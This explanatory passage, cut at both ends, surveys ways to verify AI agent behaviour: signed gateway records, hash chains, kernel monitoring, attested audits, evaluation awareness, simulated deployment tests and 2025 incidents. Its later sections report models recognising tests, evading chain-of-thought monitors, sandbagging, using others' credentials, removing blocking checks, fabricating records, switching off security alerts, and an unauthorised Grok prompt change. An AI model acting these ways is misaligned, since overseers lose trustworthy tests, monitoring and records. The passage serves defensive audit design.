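The policy field contains the hash of the rules and the mode in which the gateway applied them. In "advisory" mode, cMCP logs a refusal but lets the call through, and in "silent" mode it neither logs nor blocks. A payment that the rules forbid can therefore go through even when the hash is correct, so the provider has to check the mode too. The provider also has to check the platform, because cMCP can run on an ordinary computer, where it signs records without hardware evidence.

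The value of the appraisal depends on the verifier. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026) proposes that the format and the software stay free while companies charge for vouching for records, much as certificate authorities vouch for websites. Siddique is chief platform officer at OPAQUE, which could benefit from this arrangement. He concedes that a commercial authority would bring back some of the concentration of trust that an open format should avoid.

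The record also leaves out the refund amount, 80 euros. According to AgenTrust, the current version lists only the tool's name, the class of data and the decision for each call, to protect privacy. A payment provider knows the amount from its own accounts, but other outsiders would need to get it from the shop.

### Hash chains and transparency logs

The gateway's log is a hash chain, in which each hash covers a new entry and the hash before it:

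h_n = H(r_n, h_{n−1}),

where r_n is the nth entry and H is the hash function. Suppose the log has 500 entries, and someone changes the amount in entry 200. That changes h_200, which changes h_201, and so on up to h_500. Anyone who kept a copy of the old h_500 can see that it no longer matches.

Without such a copy, a hash chain gives little protection against anyone who holds the signing key. They can change entry 200, recompute the 301 hashes from there to the end, and sign everything again. Removing the last 50 entries is even simpler, because the first 450 still form a valid chain.

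*Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents* (Dembowski, 2026) has this problem. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and that body has not endorsed it. For each action, the agent's software writes a signed receipt with hashes of the input, the result, the policy and the previous receipt. Dembowski claims in the introduction that neither the agent nor its operator can change or delete a record undetected, but he acknowledges in the security section that anyone with the key and write access to the file of receipts can rewrite the whole chain. He recommends keeping the key in a file that only its owner can read, but the shop owns that file on its own server, so it can still rewrite the chain.

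He suggests publishing hashes outside the operator's control, or having a separate service also sign each receipt. cMCP instead keeps the key inside the TEE, so the shop cannot sign a false history unless it breaks the hardware's protection. The shop can still delete a genuine record, because it controls the disk where finished records are stored.

A transparency log is a public list that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, so it protects records from deletion once somebody has submitted them. Someone other than the agent's operator should run it. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. Proving that a record is among a million entries takes about 20 hashes. If whoever runs the log changed an old entry, the root would change, and anyone who had saved the earlier root could detect it.

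TRACE has a registry of this kind, and the transparency field is supposed to point to it. But at the end of July, Siddique wrote that anchoring the gateway's records in a public log was still in progress.

### What a signature secures

Someone who relies on the shop's records would like four things to be true of them:

- They are unaltered, so nobody has changed an entry since the gateway signed it.
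- They are complete, so every payment the agent made has an entry.
- They are accurate, so each entry matches what happened outside the machine.
- The recorded actions were right, so the payments kept to the specification.

Signing secures only that the records are unaltered, and only while the key stays secret.

Checking that a record is accurate requires evidence from the other end of the tool call, such as the payment provider's accounts. Siddique acknowledges that a record currently covers only the gateway boundary, and that including the tool server's response is a later stage of the project.

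*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft of a rival format, calls it essential to show that recorded behaviour truthfully represents actual behaviour. It defines signed records of messages, tool calls, reasoning traces and system events. These give an auditor more to compare, and contradictions between entries may expose a false one.

The rules have to determine whether an action is right, and a record can only show which rules applied. The refund of 99 pounds would produce a good TRACE record, showing that the approved rules were applied in enforcing mode and that the decision was to allow it. Siddique writes that an attestation does not prove that the policy is the right one.

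Records are still useful for finding such mistakes. A reviewer who sees both payments of 90 euros for one coat may well ask why there are two. But since a new version of MCP in July 2026, any request can go to any copy of a server, so no single component handles the whole interaction, as Siddique notes. If the shop ran two gateways, each might hold a record of one harmless-looking payment. Someone would have to match the records by order number, which the TRACE fields do not include.

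### An agent with no other way to act

Khare, writing about a session recorder called AgentTrace, explains that an MCP proxy records only the requests that pass through it, and a wrapper around a Python function records only calls to that function. A log can therefore have an unbroken hash chain and still omit half of what an agent did.

With cMCP, the shop sets the agent to send its calls to the gateway, but if the agent also has the payment company's access key, it can call the company directly. It might do so because of prompt injection, or because a developer wrote a nightly batch job that way. The money then moves without a record. AgenTrust offers a sandbox to confine the agent, but labels it experimental.

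Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, work out what completeness requires. They split the system into a planner (the language model), a gateway that approves or refuses each action, an effector that carries it out, and a recorder. Only the effector has the credentials to change anything. Before it does so, it must send an event to the recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement. If both rules hold and nobody has stolen the recorder's key, then

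for every effect m there is an event e with Seal(e) < Commit(m),

which means that the recorder sealed an entry before the effect took place. The proof is short. Every effect has to go through the effector, the effector waits for the acknowledgement, and nobody else can produce one. For the refund shop, the payment key would have to exist in exactly one place, and the agent, the developers and the batch job would all have to do without it.

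Their wider result is about how often a false account could pass all the checks. It depends on two cryptographic assumptions: that nobody can forge a signature, and that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. It also makes five assumptions about the installation:

- The gateway's signing key is safe.
- The recorder's signing key is safe.
- Every effect has an entry.
- Each step declares everything it depended on.
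- The recorder's clock never runs backwards.

The probability that an attacker gets a false account accepted is then at most

negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock,

where the three ε terms are the probabilities that the records are incomplete, that a step hides a dependency, or that the clock fails. Rhodes and Kang do not estimate these terms, and say that they depend on how well the operator manages its credentials, software and clocks. If a forgotten copy of the payment key leads to one unrecorded payment in 1,000 runs, the bound cannot be lower than 1 in 1,000, however strong the hash function is.

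On a desktop computer, the scheme added about 2.7 milliseconds both to a single tool call and to a batch of 50 parallel calls. The single call went from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, an increase of 66 percent, and the batch went from 61.2 to 63.9 milliseconds, an increase of 4.4 percent. A language model often takes seconds to write a reply, so nobody would notice the delay. Eight events take up about 1.1 kilobytes after compression. This excludes the documents and tool results that an auditor needs to replay the run, which could multiply the storage by 10 to 100 for an agent with long inputs.

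Replay is the weaker part of the design because it assumes that the same inputs always lead to the same next step. Rounding errors alone can make a language model give different outputs for the same prompt, so an auditor would probably also need the model's original outputs.

Rhodes and Kang also ran 10,000 trials with altered records and 10,000 with inserted actions that had bypassed the gateway. Their checker rejected every one. They say this result follows from the design and confirms that the mechanism works as designed, not that it is secure. The checker could reject the inserted actions because they had left events in the record without a valid approval. A payment made with a stolen key might leave no event for the checker to reject.

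Dembowski's protocol is much weaker on completeness. He recommends but does not require running the policy check and the recorder outside the agent's process, and he warns that an agent can avoid the check by starting its own log without a policy. He also claims that the absence of a "denied" receipt proves that the software never consulted the policy. This is a mistake, since there would also be no such receipt if the policy had allowed everything.

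The two designs also fail differently in a crash. In the outline of Dembowski's protocol, the software carries out an allowed action before signing and storing the receipt, so a crash in between leaves a payment without a receipt. Under Rhodes and Kang's rule, a crash can leave an entry for a payment that never happened. The second error is better for an auditor, who at least knows from the entry what to look for in the accounts.

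Sokolov's design ties a record to a measurement of the platform. It assumes that the record already exists, so it gives no verdict on a payment without one. The security chip signs a statement that covers the measurement, a hash of the recorded outcome and a fresh nonce. In his test on the emulated chip, the check therefore rejected a forged outcome presented with a genuine statement, and a replayed old statement. cMCP keeps its key in the TEE and by default treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours, so it doesn't need a new one for every record. Sokolov's design provides more recent evidence about the platform, but requires a hardware signature for each record.

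The payment provider can check whether the shop's records are complete without any of these mechanisms. If its accounts contain 1,000 refunds from the shop and the shop can produce only 990 records, ten payments bypassed the recorder or someone deleted their records. If reviewers find no breach in the 990, they can conclude only that at most 1 percent of the refunds broke the rule, since all ten missing ones might have. This comparison works for payments because someone else keeps independent accounts. An agent that reads a confidential file and puts its contents into an email may leave no independent record to compare against.

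### Watching the agent's system calls: AEGIS

Authors in this field use "behaviour" to mean different things. Some use "behavioural verifiability" to mean only that the declared computation ran, which is the kind of claim *Binding Agent ID* sets out to prove. Dembowski's "Proof-of-Behavior" covers a log of actions and policy decisions. Li and colleagues' "behavioral attestation" is closest to the everyday meaning, because AEGIS, their monitor for computing clusters, checks what an agent does.

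AEGIS partly avoids the problem of the bypassed gateway because it collects its evidence in the operating system's kernel, which a program must go through to open a file or a network connection. If the agent bypassed the gateway and connected directly to a payment company, AEGIS would still record the connection. However, it monitors only six system calls, for opening, reading and writing files, connecting to a network, sending data and starting programs. It would not record the deletion of a file, which uses a different call.

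Every second, the monitor sends a signed bundle of evidence to a central verifier, which compares it with a profile of what the agent's task permits. AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its file access, suspend it or end it, depending on how serious a violation is.

Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack, three times each, on a real machine. One kind hid instructions in a shared data file, and another used a compromised tool. AEGIS detected all twelve attacks, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. The delay comes from the one-second interval between bundles, because the researchers launched each attack halfway through it. The delay fell to 50 milliseconds with bundles every 100 milliseconds and rose to five seconds with bundles every ten seconds.

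AEGIS took half a second to detect the attacks, and by then the agents had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. In separate simulated runs, the total sent matched this median for three of the four attacks and was 521 bytes instead of 503 for the fourth. Nearly all the stolen data had therefore apparently been sent before detection, and 500 bytes is enough for several passwords. Li and colleagues say that AEGIS detects and contains violations but does not prevent the initial step.

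At the one-second setting, the verifier used about 0.04 percent of processor time. The monitoring in the kernel had more overhead, slowing programs that only opened files by 24 percent and programs that only read them by 28 percent, though real programs spend much of their time on other work. In simulations of mixed workloads, the total overhead was 1.1 percent with 10 agents and 4 percent with 500.

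AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 7 percent (the 95 percent upper bound). The detection results also depend on the researchers knowing the attacks in advance. In the simulation, AEGIS missed the attack through the compromised tool when the researchers switched off its patterns for recognising known injections. Those patterns are off by default.

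AEGIS cannot assess an action that stays within the profile. If the refund agent ran under it, the profile would have to allow connections to the payment company. The traffic is encrypted, so the monitor could record the destination and the number of bytes but not whether the refund was 80 euros or 8,000. An attacker who controls the kernel can also falsify the evidence before it is signed.

The profile can come from a person, a template, or a language model that infers the agent's needs from the task description. If the model's profile includes access to a folder that the task doesn't require, AEGIS will treat reading that folder as permitted. Li and colleagues therefore want a person to review the profile when the stakes are high.

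## Tying test results to the deployed model: Attestable Audits

Even a complete record of past refunds doesn't show the payment provider how build B will handle next month's requests. Developers usually answer that question with test results, but anyone who relies on a published result has to trust that the developer got that score with the named model and that the same model is now answering customers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check both. The test runs inside a TEE, the hardware signs the score together with a hash of the model, and each user can later check that a model with the same hash wrote the reply.

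### How an attestable audit works

The developer and the auditor have reasons not to trust each other. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. The auditor wants to keep the questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train the model to answer them well. A TEE lets both sides load their secrets into a machine that neither can look inside. The audit goes as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test, which consists of audit code and a dataset.
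2. A new enclave starts and attests to its software, much as in Proof-of-Guardrail. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then encrypt the model and the test and upload them.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that hostile code in the model or the test cannot interfere with the enclave's own software. The result is a single score, R.
4. The enclave signs a statement that ties R to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a transparency log.
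5. When the developer puts the model into service, another enclave fetches the statement, hashes the model, and shuts down if the hashes differ. Each reply then comes with an attestation that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and R.

If the model gives a dangerous answer, the user can show the attestation to the regulator as proof that the answer came from a model with a good score.

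The pseudocode in the paper's appendix signs the two hashes but not R. This contradicts the main text and is presumably a slip, but if someone implemented the pseudocode as written, whoever controlled the enclave's network connection could publish a better score next to a genuine signature.

Because the test is secret, customers see a score and a hash but not the questions, so they have to trust that the auditor and the regulator chose good ones.

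### The prototype and its costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4 bits to save memory, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: XSum (summarising articles), MMLU (answering multiple-choice questions) and ToxicChat. A small classifier labelled the ToxicChat replies as toxic or non-toxic. The table compares the enclave with an ordinary server that used the same number of processor cores, and with a graphics processor that ran the model unquantized.

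| | Enclave | Ordinary server | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues say their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor. Their own prices give that ratio for the ordinary server, but about 48 times for the enclave. A test that produces 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the graphics processor.

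Most of this overhead comes from running a language model without a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect it to fall to about five times with a graphics processor that supports TEEs. It may be lower still for a small model, since Cai and colleagues measured only a small slowdown on such hardware. Models too large for one graphics processor are harder to protect, because the protection Schnabl and colleagues considered did not extend across several processors.

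### What the signed score leaves open

An enclave may be too small for the full model, so the protocol lets a developer submit a quantized version for the audit and deploy the original. An enclave does the quantizing and signs a statement that links the hashes of the two models. The statement proves that the quantized model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. A customer could therefore verify every signature and still be using a model that the audit did not test. In the prototype, the two models' MMLU scores differed by 7.5 points, although part of that gap may come from other settings.

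The hash also identifies only the model, not the agent's instructions or tools. The ToxicChat prompts were run with a system prompt instructing the model to be a helpful assistant. If the refund shop used the same weights with its own instructions and a payment tool, the signed score would still be genuine, but the payment provider would learn almost nothing from it about how the agent handles refunds.

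To avoid depending on one hardware maker, Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' TEEs, so that users can choose which signature to trust. Each TEE would then hold the weights and the questions, and an attacker who broke any one of them could steal both.

### The zero-knowledge forerunner

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, had already tied test results to a hash of the weights without relying on special hardware. A zkSNARK is a compact zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check quickly. For each test question x_i, the developer publishes

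(x_i, f(x_i), π_i, H(W)),

where f(x_i) is the model's answer, H(W) is the hash of the secret weights W, and π_i proves that a model with those weights gave that answer. Readers can work out the score from the answers. Alternatively, the developer can make one more proof that covers only the total and keep the answers private. But private answers make the result less useful, because outsiders can no longer search them for faults that the developer did not set out to measure. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system with good overall accuracy that works much better on white and male faces.

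A user who doubts a reply can challenge the developer to prove that weights with the same hash produced it. The developer can still reply immediately because it can construct the proof afterwards. A successful proof covers only the challenged reply, but random challenges make it risky to swap the model often.

The obstacle is how long the proofs take to generate. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and a 219-gigabyte key to prove a single inference of nanoGPT, a toy language model with 250,000 parameters. Checking the proof took under three seconds. If the model answered 500 multiple-choice questions with one token each, proving the answers one after another would take 16 days, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32,000 times as many parameters. The method has improved a great deal since then. ZKTorch takes roughly as long per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, though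 perhaps on different hardware, but proving 500 answers would still take 15 days.

South and colleagues write that a verifiable result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". An evaluation's usefulness depends partly on how many trials it contains and where they come from.

### How much a clean test can show

Suppose every signature is valid and the agent passes every trial. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

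p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

An agent with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3 percent. If the refund agent handled 50,000 tasks a day across many shops, it could fail up to 150 times a day despite never having failed a test. One failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47 percent, or 237 failures a day.

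To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the company would need about 150,000 trials without a failure. At 200 tokens per trial, running them in the Attestable Audits prototype would cost about $1,740 and take one enclave 189 days. The graphics processor would finish them in less than two days for $36. Agents often produce far more than 200 tokens per task, so the real cost would probably be higher.

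The calculation assumes that the tester draws the trials independently from the same distribution as the tasks in deployment. Testers commonly violate this assumption by repeating requests. If the 1,000 trials consist of 100 requests repeated ten times each, and the agent handles a given request the same way nearly every time, the test provides little more information than 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3 percent.

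Leaving a kind of request out of the test is worse. If the test again omits the 2 percent of customers who want pounds, the bound rises from 0.3 to 2.3 percent, and more euro trials would hardly reduce it.

A developer can also choose which test results to publish. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure. A developer who repeats the whole test 20 times with fresh requests has a 64 percent chance of at least one clean result, and could publish that one with a genuine signature. A transparency log would expose this only if the developer could not omit failed attempts.

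OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safety report for the company's flagship model of September 2026. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI added an explicit warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### AgentTrust: testing an agent against its own description

An outsider testing an agent may have no sample of its real tasks, only the agent's own description. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, an open-source tool that builds a test from such a description. (AgenTrust, which publishes the cMCP gateway, has a similar name.) In the A2A protocol, the description is an "agent card", a structured file that lists the agent's skills so that other agents can send it suitable tasks.

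Red Hat's example is a weather agent whose card offers to look up current conditions in cities. AgentTrust generates three kinds of query:

- In-scope queries ask for what the card offers, such as the weather in Paris. The agent should answer them.
- Out-of-scope queries ask for something unrelated, such as scheduling a meeting. The agent should refuse.
- Near-miss queries sound similar to the declared skill but fall outside it. A question about how much snow Boston got last winter uses the vocabulary of weather, but doesn't concern current conditions.

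A language model rates each reply from 0 to 1. If the tester has access to the agent's internal records, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent used. It infers the normal pattern of tool use from the in-scope queries. As a second check, a language model judges whether each of those tools fits a declared skill.

Tool records can reveal violations that the agent's replies don't show. If the agent calls a tool that its card doesn't mention, AgentTrust sets its entire score to zero, even if the agent then politely refuses the request. If it uses its declared weather tool on an out-of-scope query, it loses half its score for that query. If it answers a question about today's weather in Tokyo from general knowledge of the climate instead of looking it up, it gets zero for that query. Someone who can see only the replies would miss the undeclared tool call and might miss the made-up weather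 report.

The test can only be as precise as the card. In Red Hat's example, the card's description covers "current weather conditions", but the card also has the tag "forecast", so one judge could reasonably mark an answer about tomorrow's rain as correct and another as a violation. A developer could also improve an agent's score by writing a vaguer card that permits more.

A card for the refund agent might say only that it processes refunds for the shop's customers. A request for a refund of 99 pounds would be in scope, and the payment tool would be the right one. The agent could pay it and get full marks while breaking the shop's only rule, because the 100-euro limit is in the specification and not on the card.

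Red Hat reports that violations cluster around near-miss queries, but gives no measurements. It also names several limits of AgentTrust. The tool tests one exchange at a time, so it would miss a problem that develops over a long conversation. If an agent has dozens of tools, the in-scope queries may never trigger the rarely used ones. The judging model may also miss the same errors the agent does, or wrongly approve a reply that a developer has written to pass its check.

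### Models that recognise a test

All these methods are vulnerable to evaluation awareness. If a model recognises when it is being tested and behaves better then than it does with customers, a signed score can be accurate for the test but misleading about the model's behaviour in deployment.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on a stage in the training of OpenAI's o3 model. This stage aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. The researchers gave the model alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend, and read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the share of samples that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during this stage, although the training included no alignment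 tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

These remarks mattered because the researchers found that o3's awareness of being tested influenced how often it misbehaved. But counting them is a poor way to tell whether the problem has gone away. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9 percent of samples late in the same stage to 2.7 percent in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI had not yet found a way to distinguish the two.

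The figures for 2026 models are mostly higher. According to Forkast, a trade publication, Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. In November, the blogger thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had since reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra. He also wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon* that evaluation awareness was much higher in Google's new model, with mixed evidence on whether it affected the results.

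Anthropic has looked for signs that its models suspect they are being tested but do not say so. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, its researchers examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activations and found signs that the model suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts. In its report on the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the rates of awareness significant and says that the model does not always verbalise it. Anthropic found significantly more verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. These findings do not show how much the awareness changes behaviour, and Anthropic observed only modest effects for Claude Opus 4.8. The percentages also come from different tests and measurement methods, so they cannot be used to rank companies.

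A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the trials as tests and always behaves perfectly in those. Only the other trials reveal anything, and the bound after n clean trials becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − a) × n).

If the model recognises 41.1 percent of the trials as tests (a = 0.411), 1,000 clean trials are still consistent with a failure rate of about 0.5 percent, or 254 failures a day at 50,000 tasks. If it recognises 99 percent, only about ten trials are useful evidence, and the agent could fail on roughly a quarter of real requests or more. The 41.1 percent comes from alignment tests, and a model might recognise a refund test more or less often. If the model recognises tests without writing anything about it, the tester doesn't know a.

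A model can also behave worse in a test than it does in deployment. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. The study compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

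The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones. Their success depended heavily on what they thought was being tested. A model succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when it correctly guessed that the testers wanted it to respect warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when it guessed that they wanted it to resist planted instructions, presumably because it took the genuine warning for an attack. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that recognising a test always makes a model look safer, and a shop could reject a good agent because of a test like this one.

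### Tests rebuilt from real traffic

One reply to the objection is to make the test so similar to ordinary use that the model has nothing to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this with production traffic, meaning real conversations with its released models:

1. They draw a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying details.
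2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones.
5. After release, the same checks on real traffic show how accurate the predictions were.

The random sample is important because OpenAI also builds tests from real conversations that its earlier models handled badly. It chose those conversations for their difficulty, so it warns that error rates on these tests are not representative of average traffic.

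Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.12 percent of the simulated conversations and 5.38 percent of the real ones as tests. By this measure, the simulation was practically indistinguishable from real use, but only one model acted as the judge, and the result applies more to chats than to agents.

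The forecasts were useful but uneven. Across several releases, Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, and the tests built from difficult conversations did so in 7 of the 13. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation showed no overall advantage over assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and was closer in 11 of 20 categories.

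The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At 50,000 replies a day, that means about 18 cases a day instead of one. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

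Agents make the service much harder to copy. The refund agent's next step depends on what the payment tool returns, and rerunning old requests with the real tool would pay customers twice. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services.

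The method was tested on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex. A judging model had to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, when guessing would give 50 percent. A more capable model might detect more of the simulations. In December 2026, as Infobae reported, OpenAI warned that models can recognise even simulations based on real conversations if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers, and that a test which seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

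Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. It received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reasonably presents this as a sign of better alignment, but the rate could still be high. The tasks also came from OpenAI's own staff, and a shop's customers ask for different things.

Past traffic cannot contain requests that only a new ability makes possible. A simulation can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Similarly, by the formula for clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as three per million after a million clean replies.

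Outsiders usually have no access to a developer's traffic. Williams and colleagues repeated their experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the typical error rose from 1.75 to 2.44 times the true rate. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. This is enough for a rough independent check on a chatbot, but they did not test whether public data works as well for agents. A TEE could in principle run an auditor's test on a developer's private traffic without showing the auditor that traffic.

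### Monitoring after release

Monitoring avoids the difference between tests and deployment, because it observes the agent at work. It also produces a large sample quickly. If the company with 50,000 tasks a day checks all of them and finds no failure, the bound for that day is 0.006 percent, or three failures. But the monitor may overlook some failures. If it detects only a share r of them, the bound is

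p ≈ 3 / (r × n).

With r = 0.5, a day without an alarm is compatible with six failures. The company also has to assume that tomorrow's requests will resemble today's, which may not be true in the week after Christmas.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began to monitor all external use where the model calls tools, looking for signs that it is acting against its developers' or users' intentions. Some monitors read the model's chain of thought, which is becoming a less reliable source of evidence. OpenAI found that Astra controls the content of its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and includes less incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. The tests don't measure how often the model would do this without being told to, but they make it hard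 to know r for the failures that matter most.

Passages quoted by thezvi say that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Monitors that look only at actions may work better. Forkast reports that OpenAI found Astra easier to monitor by its actions alone than GPT-5.6 Sol was. For the refund agent, the payment calls contain most of what a monitor needs. A rule that converts each amount into euros and adds up the payments for each order would catch both the 99 pounds and the two halves of the coat refund, whatever the model wrote in its reasoning.

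OpenAI also uses auditing agents, which search for failures using a lot of computing power. According to Infobae, these agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible, and developers can then fix it. It doesn't measure how often failures occur, because the agents seek them out instead of sampling ordinary requests.

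A monitor also has to be outside the agent's control. Infobae recounts a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include the monitoring system's notifications and switched off the security alerts.

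## Three incidents of 2025: Grok, GPT-4o and Claude

In 2025, users of three AI products noticed problems, and each developer later published an explanation. xAI's chatbot Grok was running with a system prompt that the company had not approved. OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o it intended to release, but the model flattered its users. Anthropic ran the right Claude models on servers and software that had faults. Outsiders could not inspect any of these systems, so this section relies largely on the developers' accounts.

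### Grok: an unauthorised prompt

Grok answers users' questions on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began adding comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence behind it, to replies on unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* gives the example of a question about why business software is hard to replace. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change bypassed the company's review process for prompts and instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

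xAI did not name the person, publish the added text or explain how the change had escaped review. Grok blamed a "rogue employee", but that was model output, and no better as evidence than the refund agent's claim to have paid 80 euros. xAI had offered a similar explanation in February, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalled, after Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

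The serving software could have exposed the May change by comparing the prompt's hash with an approved one, as Nguyen and Husain's check does. It would have had to do this every time it loaded a prompt, because a check only at start-up would miss a change to a bot that was already running. The check would also have been reliable only if the person who edited the prompt could not edit the list of approved hashes. It is unclear whether this was true at xAI, since someone who could get round a review might have been able to edit the list too.

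After the incident, xAI promised stricter checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing its prompts on GitHub. Few competitors did this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) gives Google DeepMind and Meta the verdict "no transparency" for their most advanced systems. Publication lets outsiders judge the prompts xAI has approved. Willison (2025), for example, used the published files to follow a set of corrections in July, including an instruction that Grok should not trust outside sources about its own identity.

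Publishing a prompt does not prove that it is the one in use. After Grok posted antisemitic replies in 2025, xAI blamed a prompt containing a line that told Grok it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the history of the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the problem to an update in "an upstream code path" and removed some outdated code. The line seems to have reached the model from outside the published files, so checking a hash of those files would not have revealed it.

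The prompt files on xAI's GitHub page are templates, with gaps that software fills in before sending the text to the model. The final text can differ between requests, so it has no single approved hash. A useful measurement would have to cover the template and all the code that can add to it.

Users also cannot settle the matter by asking the chatbot. Someone seemed to have got Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, to print its prompt, but Willison warned that it might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a search and repeated that.

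### GPT-4o: the update that OpenAI intended

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

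The update had gone through OpenAI's normal review:

- Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
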